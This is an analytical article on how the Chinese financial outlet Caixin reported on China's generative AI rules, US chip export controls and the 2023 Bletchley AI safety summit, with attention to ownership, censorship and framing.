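# Caixin's Reporting on AI Regulation and AI Safety Diplomacy, 2023 to 2025

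## What Caixin is and how its coverage can be read

Caixin (财新) is a Chinese financial news group based in Beijing. It publishes a Chinese news site, a weekly magazine called Caixin Weekly (财新周刊) and a separate English-language site, Caixin Global. It mainly covers banks, companies and economic policy. Since 2023 this coverage has included China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI services, the American export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers, and the summits and talks where governments discuss the dangers of AI. Officials, executives and investors read Caixin, so its coverage gives outsiders some idea of how Chinese business and policy circles see AI governance. How good an idea it gives depends on who pays for Caixin, what the state lets it publish, and which kind of text one is reading.

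### Founder, owners and income

Hu Shuli (胡舒立), a journalist who had started the business magazine *Caijing* in 1998, founded Caixin after breaking with *Caijing*'s backers, whom she had fought for weeks over sensitive stories and pay. She left in November 2009 with most of the newsroom, and by January 2010 they had a new company. Their first magazine was *Century Weekly*, since renamed *Caixin Weekly*. Its launch statement, which China Digital Times reproduced from *The Independent*, promised to support professional journalism, push reform forward and protect the public's right to know. A Chinese periodical needs an official sponsor, and World Policy Conference's *Caixin Media Company* describes the magazine as a joint production with the China Institute for Reform and Development, a well-placed think tank.

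Associated Press' *China boots Caixin financial news from approved media list* (2021) is only partly right, historically, to call Caixin "privately funded, unlike most state-run media". Caixin's first large investor, the state-owned newspaper company Zhejiang Daily Press Group, took 40 percent. The internet company Tencent bought a stake of undisclosed size in 2012. In December 2013 the investment fund China Media Capital bought Zhejiang Daily's 40 percent and became the largest shareholder. The fund's chairman, Li Ruigang, also chairs Caixin.

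Subscriptions matter more to Caixin than to most Chinese media. In November 2017 it became the first major Chinese publication to charge for most of its online content. It had about 200,000 digital subscribers a year later, a million by June 2023 and, by Hu's count, more than 1.2 million in May 2024. Besides news, Caixin lists databases, indices, industry research and financial training among its products. In an older company profile, it also lists conferences and custom publishing, with China Construction Bank and Huatai Securities among the clients. Neither description gives revenue by business line. Still, some of the institutions Caixin reports on are also its customers, which is relevant when reading its coverage of industries with money to spend on conferences.

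The claim that Caixin's readers are an elite comes mostly from Caixin. On its Chinese homepage, Caixin says it serves the elites of politics, academia and industry. In a sales brochure from about 2019, it told prospective institutional customers that more than half its readers were senior executives, and that many others worked in think tanks, banks, government agencies and state-owned enterprises. Caixin had good reason to flatter its audience in a brochure, and its 1.2 million subscribers cannot all hold senior positions. It is safer to say that Caixin writes for decision-makers than that it knows what they think.

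### What the regulator permits

Online news in China falls under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. It relies mainly on a set of rules from 2017, which DigiChina has published in English as *Internet News Information Service Management Regulations* (2017). The rules define news broadly, as reporting and comment on politics, economics, military matters, foreign affairs and other public affairs, so articles on AI regulation and AI diplomacy both count. A site needs a licence, and only news organisations, companies they control, or bodies under a news or propaganda department can get one for original reporting. The editor-in-chief must be a Chinese citizen, and the site must file the appointment with the authorities. Reporters need a state-issued press card. Fines are small, 30,000 yuan at most, so the more serious threat to a daily news business is the CAC's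 power to suspend a site's news updates.

Article 8 of the same rules bars private capital from online newsgathering. When Chinese regulators addressed private investment in news again in October 2021, Bloomberg News' *China Removes Caixin From List of Official News Outlets* (2021) treated the ban as a new proposal, whereas the *South China Morning Post* reporter William Zheng, in *China’s expanded news source list ‘signals tighter media control’*, wrote that officials had underscored an existing one. The 2017 text supports Zheng's account for online reporting. Caixin, whose shareholders include Tencent, has therefore operated for years under a clause that officials could choose to interpret strictly.

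The CAC also leads on China's generative AI rules, including the Interim Measures of 2023 and the labeling rules of 2025, so Caixin's reporters are covering their own supervisor when they write about AI regulation.

Caixin has quarrelled publicly with the CAC at least once. In March 2016 the CAC had an article removed from Caixin's Chinese site as "illegal content". In the article, Jiang Hong, a member of China's top political advisory body, had argued that advisers should be free to give the party and government their opinions. Caixin then took the very unusual step of reporting the deletion in English and, as Bloomberg News recalled, describing the CAC as "a government censorship organ". Hu described her own method less defiantly in 2005, while still at *Caijing*, when she told the *New York Times* that she would press against the limits on Chinese journalists without overstepping them.

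#### The 2021 list

On 20 October 2021 the CAC published a new list of news sources that other Chinese websites may republish, and Caixin was not on it. China Media Project's *China Updates Rules on Reposting News* (2021) compared the two editions and found Caixin's site in the Beijing section of the 2016 list but not in that section of the new one. Caixin was dropped even though the list grew from 340 sources to about 1,358, mainly because the CAC added hundreds of official social media accounts. Zheng noted that *Caijing*, *The Economic Observer* and the *21st Century Business Herald* were also missing, but of the four commercial titles, only Caixin had been on the earlier list.

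Nobody outside the CAC knows why it dropped Caixin from the list of news sources. The regulator said in general terms that it had removed outlets that no longer met the conditions, performed poorly or lacked influence. The last reason is hard to apply to Caixin. A month later Xie Dengke, the CAC official in charge of online news, defended the list at a press briefing as a cure for "chaotic dissemination". He did not comment on Caixin's exclusion, according to the Inquirer's *China says update of news-sources list meant to fix ‘chaotic dissemination’* (2021). Caixin declined to comment, The Fiji Times (2021) reported. The full headline on Bloomberg's story said Caixin was removed "after it angered officials", but the story describes past friction and gives no evidence that any particular article caused the removal.

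The consequences were narrower than some early reports implied. Portals such as Sina could no longer carry Caixin's news, even with its permission, so Caixin lost casual readers who would have come across its stories on other sites. But the list governs only republication, and Caixin went on reporting. China Media Project warned at the time against overstating the damage, since Caixin already restricted copying and kept much of its work behind the paywall. The observers Zheng consulted also expected little effect. Subscription figures are consistent with these assessments. By June 2022 Caixin had around 850,000 digital subscribers, 21 percent more than in the first half of 2021.

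The CAC next revised the list on 14 August 2025. China Media Project (2025) counted 1,456 sources on it. Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout* (2025) counted 1,459 and found that *Sanlian Life Weekly*, which had just run sensitive investigations, was no longer on it. Neither mentions Caixin returning to the list. So Caixin published nearly all of its AI coverage from 2023 to 2025 while other Chinese sites could not republish its articles. It therefore had reasons to be cautious about the CAC, and silence or mild language in its articles on CAC rules is weak evidence that it approved of them.

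### Whose view a text expresses

Not every article on Caixin's site represents Caixin's own view. Its own news reports carry a reporter's name and usually an editor's. The newsroom's judgement shows in which fact reporters put first, whom they quote and whom they quote last, but the opinions in the reports belong to the people quoted. Longer pieces, which the English site labels "In Depth" or "Cover Story", give reporters room to explain causes and to contrast the views of officials with those of companies and lawyers. They are therefore better evidence of how the newsroom understands a subject than a same-day report on a new regulation.

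Caixin Global runs some stories from news agencies, in the agencies' wording. These show that Caixin chose to run them, but little else about its views. Caixin Global's menu also has separate sections for ThinkChina, a Singapore-based magazine, and for paid promotion, and neither is a guide to what Caixin's editors think.

Caixin's briefs and newsletters mostly repackage existing stories. Caixin Global published a feature on undersea data centers, "Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power", on 26 June 2026, and three days later its daily newsletter, CX Daily, led with the same title. Anyone counting articles to measure Caixin's interest in a topic would count that one twice. Briefs can also lead to undercounting, because they group several items under a headline that names only one of them.

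Caixin publishes its own opinion in the magazine's unsigned editorial column, 财新观察 (the "Caixin editorial"). *财新观察｜及时谋划出台务实管用的增量政策* (2026), for example, calls for timely and practical new economic policies, and its summary line refers to reform dividends and "high-quality development", which is the party's own vocabulary. Another editorial, on Caixin's homepage in June 2026, had a headline calling for a "clear" (清朗) online environment for business, and the CAC uses the same word for its internet clean-up campaigns. Caixin may sometimes use the state's terms in its editorials because it agrees with them, or because it has to when asking officials for something, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

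Signed commentary expresses its author's view. Caixin's English site, Caixin Global, labels it in the headline, as with "Commentary: Will the Midterms Usher In an AI Crackdown?", which ran among its news headlines in November 2026. When Caixin publishes a professor's argument, it shows that editors thought the argument worth printing and safe to print. A series of commentaries on one side would be stronger evidence of Caixin's own position, though the range of authors would still reflect who was willing to write.

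### Four questions to put to a text

"Framing" is a loose word in everyday use. The American communication scholar Robert Entman tightened it in 1993, in an article in the *Journal of Communication* titled *Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*. To frame, in his account, is to pick out some parts of a perceived reality and make them prominent in a text, so as to promote a certain definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement and a remedy. That gives four questions:

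- What is the problem?
- What causes it?
- How does the text judge it?
- What remedy does it offer?

Entman added that one sentence can perform several of these functions, that many sentences perform none, and that a text need not perform all four.

A recent news report shows how the questions work and what can go wrong. Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026) covers draft CAC rules on how minors use the internet. The headline, summary line and photo caption alone answer all the questions. The problem is internet addiction and harmful content. The cause is that the internet is merging quickly with AI and big data and spreading into children's lives. The remedy, given in the headline, is to limit algorithms that lure users on and to forbid virtual companions for minors. The judgement is that the rules are a necessary response to a worldwide trend in internet governance.

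The frame is complete, and almost all of it comes from the CAC. The caption and the summary line both attribute their claims with "the CAC says". Caixin speaks in its own voice only at the start of the summary line, where it notes that several countries already restrict social media for under-16s. That clause happens to support the regulator's case. A fair reading is that Caixin passed on the official frame, with attribution, and added a fact that makes it look reasonable, not that the whole frame is Caixin's opinion. So a reader asking any of the four questions also needs to ask who is speaking.

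The questions identify how a text frames its subject, but close reading cannot show how Chinese elites, such as officials or investors, interpreted it.

### What the archive leaves out

Most Caixin articles are for subscribers. Other readers see only the headline, the summary line and the opening paragraphs, often just two of them. A news report on a regulation normally opens with what the regulator did and its stated reasons. Objections, such as a lawyer finding a clause unworkable or a company fearing the cost, tend to come further down. Caixin's reports will therefore look closer to the official line than they are if judged by their openings. Someone who has read only the opening paragraphs can conclude that Caixin led with the official reason, but not that it raised no objection.

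Pages from 2025 also include summaries that Caixin marks as AI-generated. They are useful for finding out what an article covers, but they are much less useful for studying its framing and cannot establish its tone, because a model chose the words. Shortening an article can also easily turn "the ministry said the controls were unjustified" into a flat statement that they were, so an attribution missing from the summary may well be in the article.

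The two language editions also differ enough that neither can substitute for the other. Caixin Global translates a selection of the Chinese output and adds its own reporting, so English readers see what editors expected foreigners to want. Translation also changes emphasis. In June 2026 Caixin's Chinese homepage carried an opinion piece that criticized firms in its title for buying lawyers the way they buy tables and chairs. Three days later Caixin Global ran what is almost certainly the same piece under the milder title "Chinese Companies Can't Go Global on Cut-Rate Legal Advice". In the 2016 censorship dispute, the English edition was the blunter one, and its blunt wording appeared after the Chinese article was gone.

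Failing to find a Caixin article on an event is weak evidence that Caixin didn't cover it. The article may be behind the paywall, where search engines index only a line or two. It may have run only in the Chinese magazine, or as one item in a news brief. The searcher may have used a different Chinese spelling of a foreign name than Caixin did. Bletchley, the English estate that hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, has more than one. The article may also have been taken down on orders, as happened to the Jiang Hong piece, which outsiders know about only because Caixin reported the deletion. And because portals are not allowed to republish Caixin's news, there are fewer lawful copies to find elsewhere. An empty result begins to suggest that Caixin didn't cover an event only if the same search readily finds its reports on related events from the same week.

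## News reports on China's rules for generative AI

### The draft of April 2023

On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release set off a rush among Chinese technology companies, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI. Caixin Global covered them twice that evening. It first ran a wire story, Bloomberg's *China Plans to Mandate Reviews for ChatGPT-Like AI Services* (2023). The free opening paragraphs focus on what a mandatory security review would mean for companies, in Bloomberg's words "casting uncertainty" over chatbots that Baidu and others had already unveiled. Eighty minutes later, Caixin published its own roundup, *Tech Insider* (2023), with "Tighter Oversight" in the headline and a photo caption to the same effect. The free text under the caption starts with a different story, about Chinese chatbot makers' trouble with chips. The headline and caption are therefore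 the only open evidence of how Caixin's newsroom read the draft, and both treat it as a matter of control.

The word "tighter" was a fair description of the draft rules, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated in full for DigiChina as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. Under Article 6, before offering any generative AI product to the public, a company had to submit a security assessment to the CAC and file its algorithm, which means registering details of how the system works. The company also had to guarantee that its training data was accurate and its output true, which no chatbot maker could honestly promise. If a chatbot produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain the model so that it would not do so again.

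### What the final text changed

Seven agencies led by the CAC published the final Interim Measures on 13 July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Most of the changes favoured companies:

| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and in-house use | No exemption | Exempt if the public in mainland China has no access |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service for the public, before launch | Services able to sway opinion or mobilize the public |
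| Training data | Provider guarantees accuracy | Provider takes effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective steps to improve accuracy |
| Users | Provider checks real identities | Provider signs a service agreement with registered users |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months | Stop it promptly, retrain and report it; no fixed deadline |
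| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in some cases | None of its own; penalties in other laws still apply |

Library of Congress' *China*, a July 2023 comparison of the draft and the Interim Measures, notes that the agencies removed the draft's language holding providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data. This concession is smaller than it looks, because Article 7 of the Interim Measures still requires providers to use data and underlying models from lawful sources.

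The final Interim Measures apply to companies that offer the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content, even if they provide it through a programming interface (API) that other companies build on. These companies must keep out forbidden content, protect users' data and label generated images and video. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only from providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the Library of Congress's wording. Chinese regulators had used this phrase for years to describe online services through which people can influence or organise one another.

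### Caixin and Bloomberg on the final rules

Caixin published its own report, *China Issues Final Guidelines for Managing Generative AI Services* (2023), on the evening of 14 July. Two paragraphs are free to read. In the first, Caixin reports that China issued the guidelines while its technology giants "continued their fevered pursuit" of the new technology. In the second, it reports that providers "should carry out a security review and register their algorithms with the government" and that seven agencies released the rules.

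The second paragraph describes the law too broadly. It gives no condition for the duty to undergo a review, so it fits Article 6 of the April draft better than Article 17 of the final text. An executive who stopped reading there would have thought that every provider needed a review.

Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023), which is available in full, makes the same slip. Its body says that providers must undergo review and registration, without saying that this applies only to some of them, and adds that the April draft had required the same. A list of changes at the end quotes Article 17, including its condition, but as an example of lighter punishments and constraints, and does not mention who is now exempt. Since a foreign agency with no reason to protect the CAC made the same omission, it is poor evidence of a slant at Caixin.

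Caixin's sentence also did little practical harm to anyone running a chatbot, because regulators generally apply the condition to all generative AI products open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The article drew on official documents and on interviews between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The sentence could mislead companies whose products aren't open to the public, such as a manufacturer building a model for its own engineers. Even for these companies the boundary is uncertain, because some of the industry insiders whose accounts Bit Wise collected thought that regulators had stretched the rules to cover a few products meant only for business customers.

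The two reports differ much more in what they put first. Bloomberg opens by saying that China "has loosened some of the guardrails" it had proposed, because it recognised the need to compete for leadership in AI. It then cites three outside experts on the change. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, said the final version "significantly watered down" many of the draft's requirements. You Chuanman, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, thought the abandoned three-month deadline could have been daunting for companies. The investor Frances Du expected entrepreneurs to turn towards business software and grow more cautious about consumer products. She also worried that the involvement of seven agencies would make enforcement harder to predict. Caixin's opening also gives the number of agencies, but only to say who issued the rules.

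Caixin's April headline announced tighter oversight. Its July headline and two free paragraphs announced the final guidelines without mentioning that the rules had become milder. As background, Caixin described a "fevered" commercial race among Chinese companies, whereas Bloomberg put the rules in the context of rivalry with Washington. "Fevered" may hint that the companies needed to slow down, but one adjective is weak evidence of that.

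The subscriber-only part of the article could change this picture considerably. It may give Article 17's condition, list the concessions and quote lawyers on both. The headline begins with "Update:", so Caixin had probably added to an earlier version, possibly with a comparison to the draft. If the subscriber-only part does cover these points, subscribers learned what Bloomberg's readers learned, but later in the text, and the two reports differed only in emphasis. Caixin still opened with the companies' race and the duty to register, while Bloomberg opened with the retreat. The free text on the rules in Caixin's *Tech Insider* brief from the same evening repeats the report's first paragraph word for word.

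### The first approved chatbots

The Interim Measures had been in force for two weeks when the first chatbots opened to the public. On 30 August, Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) led with the news that the CAC had cleared a first batch of services, including those of Baidu and SenseTime, according to people familiar with the matter. The next day, TechNode's *11 Chinese tech companies granted permission to fully release ChatGPT-like tools* (2023) reported that eight organisations had been approved and that three more, Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, were preparing to launch.

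That afternoon, Caixin's *Baidu Opens AI-Powered ERNIE Bot to Public* (2023) covered the launch as a product story. Its two free paragraphs report that anyone could now download Baidu's chatbot and mention other applications to come. They cite only Baidu and do not mention the regulator, whose approval had made the launch possible.

On the first day the new system produced a visible result, Caixin opened its report with Baidu. Its business desk may simply have written up a statement that Baidu had put out. Caution about the CAC could also explain the choice, since the approvals were known mainly through leaks and the CAC's running list of filed services dates only from April 2024. But TechNode took some of its details from two Chinese outlets, *Beijing News* and *China Star Market*, so the subject was not closed to the domestic press. Caixin may well have covered the approvals beyond the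 free text, since the report opens with the label "What's new", which suggests that background follows.

### Filing in practice

Caixin's July report used the phrase "register their algorithms". China has two filings, and lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise regarded one of them, algorithm filing (算法备案), as largely a formality. It began in March 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds, short-video apps and online shops, according to the law firm Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI regulation. A provider has ten working days after launch to submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. A guide from the Guangzhou city government also lists a letter of commitment and a statement on how the company handles algorithm security.

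The second filing covers the generative AI service itself, and it is much harder. The Interim Measures don't spell it out. Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and the algorithm filing, and regulators built the rest in practice, which is why lawyers speak of a dual registration system. Bit Wise describes roughly this sequence for a public chatbot:

1. The company completes the ordinary algorithm filing.
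2. It sends the provincial branch of the CAC a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It opens test accounts, so that officials, or agencies working for them, can question the model before launch.
4. If the answers don't satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and the testing starts again.
5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name.

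Officials don't disclose what they test, but the people Bit Wise spoke to all expected the content of the answers to matter most. Accounts conflicted on other points, such as whether the company or the CAC starts the process and whether provincial offices run their own tests or just pass documents to Beijing.

Specialists disagree about whether registration amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang, whom Bloomberg had quoted on the softened text, has written that many companies now need only register their assessments with local offices and don't need a licence. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy, argues that regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan's view for public chatbots, since officials get access before launch and can keep a service offline. No company formally fails,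 but it may have to repeat the process for a long time.

Local CAC offices handle a lighter procedure, registration (登记), for applications that simply call a model another company has already filed. English reports often use "register" for all three procedures, so readers can't tell from the word alone which one a company has been through.

The number of accepted filings has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 by August 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services and 435 registered applications at the end of 2025. The latest count, from the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), is 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications or functions by 31 October 2026. The CAC accepted 133 filings in September and October, including three for services that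 run on the phone itself. These figures don't show how strict the process is, because the CAC publishes only the filings it accepts.

Caixin's readers would have had good reason to want the filing process explained, because filing determines when a company can start selling to the public, and investors can't learn from the published law how long it takes. A short search found no Caixin report devoted to filing, though Caixin may have covered it in stories about companies.

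### The labeling rules

The April draft and the Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and video, but only by reference to earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for technology such as face-swapping and synthetic voices. The CAC published detailed draft rules on labeling on 14 September 2024 and took comments for a month. *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024), from the state news agency Xinhua, gave their purpose as protecting national security and public interests. Sixth Tone's *China Proposes Mandatory Labeling of AI-Generated Content* linked them to a surge in AI-related fraud.

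The Cyberspace Administration of China published the final text on 14 March 2025 in its *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025), and the rules took effect on 1 September. This time, very little had changed since the draft, according to Trivium China's *CAC finalizes AI labeling rules* (2025). A mandatory national standard, described in Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), sets out the labeling methods.

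The rules require the company whose AI generates a video to add a visible label, such as a watermark or a line of text. For sound, the label can be a spoken notice. The company must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, which platforms can read. The person who uploads the video must declare that AI made it. The platform then does its own check. If it finds the hidden label, it marks the video as AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the user has declared AI, it marks the video as "possibly AI-generated". If there is neither, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the video as "suspected". Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that in each case the platform also adds its own metadata recording which category it chose.

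According to SESEC's *China’s Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*, the draft allowed a provider to leave off the visible label at a user's request if a user agreement set out who was responsible for labeling.

### How Caixin reported the labels

Caixin reports on the September 2024 draft and March 2025 text of the labeling rules are as hard to find as its reports on filing. Its coverage of the rules' start date is easier to judge. The free part of *Tech Brief (Sept. 2): China Rolls Out Mandatory AI Labeling* (2025) has a short item on the duty to label and the platforms' duty to check and add warnings, but it doesn't mention hidden labels. A longer report, *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), followed early the next morning, with two free paragraphs and an AI-generated summary.

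China Economic Review's *China enforces AI content labelling rules* credits Caixin and begins with the two free paragraphs of Caixin's article almost word for word. The next two paragraphs, on the kinds of label and the duties of platforms and users, most likely come from the subscriber-only part of the same article. They explain the rules without quotations or any comment on whether the system will work.

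Caixin presents the problem as misuse. Its headline uses the word, and the brief names the harm as "the spread of false information". Both terms match the official account. When the final text appeared in March, *AI labeling to fight spread of fake info* (Xu, 2025), a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*, gave the aims as combating the misuse of AI and the spread of false information, and then cited a CAC spokesperson. Caixin used the same terms without attributing them, so its headline presents the regulator's purpose as fact. The rival financial outlet Yicai was more careful. Its report, *China’s New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect*, states that "the authorities" blame the rapid growth of generative AI and cite misinformation, fraud and impersonation, whereas Caixin's free text gives no cause.

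The article's view of the rules is hard to determine. It calls them "long-anticipated", which suggests they were due, or at least no surprise, but in the same sentence it uses "forcing", which puts the burden on companies. Neither word amounts to approval or complaint, and the free paragraphs quote nobody.

Caixin's coverage of the remedy seems to focus mainly on what companies did. Most of the AI-generated summary concerns compliance, and it names DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, SenseTime, the video app Douyin and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu. Zhipu's chatbot now shows an "AI-generated" notice and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy. Douyin asks creators to declare AI use and uses technical tools to look for it when they don't. Xiaohongshu published a three-step guide to tagging. This reporting is useful to an executive at a competitor because it shows what the industry has accepted as good enough.

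The free text and the summary name four agencies and several large Chinese companies. They do not mention lawyers, academics, users, or small developers who have to pay for the changes. They also do not mention foreign companies, although SESEC notes that the European Union Chamber of Commerce had collected feedback on the draft from European firms. The full article may include some of these groups.

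The state broadcaster CCTV News (2025) quoted legal scholars who supported the rules but also explained a consequence missing from the free text and summary of Caixin's report. Companies may have to describe their watermarks and metadata formats when they file an algorithm or undergo a security assessment, and law enforcement can use those details to trace illegal content to a provider or an individual user. Caixin's summary mentions traceability only as a feature Douyin has added. The free text doesn't address whether labels also make users easier to identify, which is an obvious question for an independent newsroom.

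"Enforces" in Caixin's headline means only that the rules had begun to apply. The summary mentions a three-month campaign against AI misuse that regulators launched in April 2025, but it doesn't mention any penalties or give an example of a company facing action. Action against unlabeled content came later. In February 2026, the law firm Merits & Tree listed a CAC crackdown on false information spread without AI labels among the month's regulatory news. By July, the firm's monthly bulletin was reporting the first results of a wider campaign against abuses of AI applications. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in that campaign.

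## News reports on chip export controls and AI diplomacy

Unlike the CAC, the US Commerce Department has no power over Caixin. Beijing also condemns American chip controls, so a Chinese newsroom risks little by attacking them. If Caixin still reports on them neutrally, fear of a regulator is probably not the reason.

### The tightening of October 2023

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in the autumn of 2022. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, altered its A100 and H100 processors just enough to keep selling them to Chinese customers as the A800 and H800. Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, called this "a clever tweak". It worked for less than a year, until the Commerce Department changed the technical definition of a restricted chip on 17 October 2023. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) concluded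 that the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2 now appeared to be off limits to all Chinese buyers.

Washington also put two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries on its "entity list". Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to a company on this list, and in this case officials would normally refuse one. The restriction also covers some goods made abroad with American software or technology, which is a serious problem for a company that designs chips and pays foreign factories to make them.

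Caixin's fullest open text on these rules is a newsletter item from 20 October, Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About Tightened U.S. Rules Over Chip Exports* (2023). The first of its two free paragraphs describes the update as a move to close "loopholes" and as "further blocking China's access to American technology". The two phrases come from different sides of the argument. Calling Nvidia's legal substitutes a loophole implies accepting the purpose of the controls. But Washington said that purpose was to keep the most advanced chips from China's military, not to cut China off from American technology. The free text doesn't mention the military reason.

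The second paragraph sets out the changes to the definition of a restricted chip, the list of controlled manufacturing equipment and the membership of the entity list. Caixin's free text cites only a Commerce Department press release, quotes no Chinese official and names none of the affected companies. The first sentence presents the matter as rivalry over technology, but the rest reads like a compliance notice for buyers checking what they can still buy. Chinese objections and the effect on Nvidia's customers may well appear in the subscriber-only part.

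Five days later, Caixin Global ran a Nikkei Asia wire story based on a company filing, *U.S. Tells Nvidia to Halt Shipping Some AI Chips to China Immediately* (2023).

### The H20 reversals of 2025

The H20 was a less powerful chip that Nvidia sold specifically in China. In April 2025 the US government stopped those sales too. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion and that its shares fell almost 7 percent in after-hours trading. Washington reversed the decision three months later, and on 15 July Nvidia announced that it could sell the H20 in China again.

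Caixin Weekly covered the reversal at length on 26 July in *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls* (Liu and Lu, 2025). The article's three free paragraphs begin with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said little in public about China since the first restrictions. They then cover the London trade talks in June and a statement by China's commerce ministry that it would speed up exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and electronics. The last free paragraph reports Nvidia's announcement and US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's confirmation a day later that the H20 was part of the rare earth negotiations.

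This opening treats the chip as a business matter that two governments settled by bargaining, with each giving up some of what the other needed. In the Chinese, Liu and Lu show mild approval by calling the change in June a 转机, a turn for the better, which Caixin's AI translation reduces to "a turning point". The translation also mistranslates the ministry's statement. The Chinese says the United States is to lift restrictions on China (对华有关限制措施), which could include chip controls, but the English has it lifting restrictions "on Chinese imports", which would have nothing to do with chips.

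Most of the article is for subscribers, but judging by its AI-generated summary, it covers efforts by China and the United States to depend less on each other. It reports that Baidu had a cluster of 30,000 of its own chips running by April 2025 and that first-quarter revenue at the chip designer Cambricon rose more than fortyfold in a year. It also lists Moore Threads, which Washington blacklisted in 2023, among the companies advancing quickly. On the American side, the Defense Department invested $400 million in MP Materials, the country's only significant rare earth miner.

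According to the summary, Caixin also did its own reporting. Siemens, Synopsys and Cadence, the three main suppliers of chip-design software, confirmed to Caixin that Washington had lifted its restrictions on their sales to China. For the investors' view, Caixin cited Jinyuan Securities, a Chinese brokerage, which said the H20 decision eased fears of a complete technological split. The summary mostly treats security as security of supply and doesn't mention Washington's worry about military use, though this gap may come from the AI-generated summary rather than Caixin's reporting. The same AI-generated material gives an Australian mining company the Chinese name of Enflame, a chip designer, so its details need checking.

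Caixin Global (2025) later reported that in August, Washington asked Nvidia for 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cited people familiar with the matter who said Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, especially for government or national security work.

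The free paragraph of Caixin Global's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia’s China Market, CEO Says* (October 2025) reports Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He blamed American export controls and called the policy a "mistake" that could harm American interests. Caixin attributes these claims to him in both the headline and the text. The paragraph looks incomplete because it gives only the American cause, although Washington had reopened H20 sales in July and Beijing was discouraging purchases. Caixin may mention the Chinese guidance later in the article, though it would have had reason to be careful with unpublished instructions from its own government.

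Huang was a convenient source for a Chinese outlet because he was an American executive whose criticism of American policy supported Beijing's position. He also wanted to sell chips, an interest Caixin's business readers would recognize, and many of them wanted to buy.

In December President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. The AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's 9 December report (2025) mentions trade negotiations and "ongoing security concerns" as background to the decision. It is the only one of these Caixin texts where readers can see the American security argument without a subscription.

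### Bletchley and China's governance initiative

At the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023, China, 27 other countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most advanced AI. The signatories resolved to support an international network of research on AI safety and to keep talking, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the opening session.

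He also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had announced two weeks earlier. *China takes safety initiative at AI summit in England* (Xing, 2023) reports that China did so at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries that take part in its overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative covers AI's development, safety and governance, and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a plain reference to export controls. Chinese policy therefore addressed export controls and AI safety together, while Caixin's readers read about them separately in chip news and summit news.

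Seven searches, three in English and four in Chinese, found no Caixin report on Bletchley, though one may still exist. Without it, nobody can say whether Caixin added reporting of its own or repeated the official account, but other outlets show what was available to it:

- Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) opens with China's call for cooperation, and its summary line asks for more representation of developing countries.
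- Gale and Xing (2023), in *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, a report for *China Daily*, lead with China's willingness to communicate about safety and to help build an "open, fair, and effective" international framework.
- Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) puts China's agreement with Western governments first.
- Huanqiu's *首个全球性AI声明* starts from the danger. Its first full sentence after the summary points reports that 28 countries and the EU agree AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity.

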